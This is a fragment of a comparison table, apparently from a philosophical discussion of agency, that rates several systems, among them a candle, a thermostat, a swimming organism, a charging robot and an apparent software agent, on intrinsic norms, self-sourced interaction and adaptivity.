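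| Intrinsic norms | At most a stake. It can go out but cannot make a mistake. | No. Somebody else chose the temperature. | Yes, in a modest sense. It can fail to do what its survival requires. | No. Its designers chose when it should recharge. | No. Failing at a task does not threaten its existence. |
| Being the source of its interactions | No. It draws in air but cannot change how it does so. | Partly. It switches the heating, but the room's temperature triggers it. | Yes. Its internal state affects when it tumbles. | Largely. Its own battery reading sends it to the charger. | Largely. Its plans and notes change what it does next. |
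| Adaptivity | No. It burns the same way as the wax runs low. | No. It responds to the room and not to any threat to itself. | Yes. It changes how it swims when food becomes scarce. | Only in a weak form. It acts before the battery is empty, but an empty battery would not destroy it. | Only in a weak form. It can manage a budget, but running out of money would not destroy it. |
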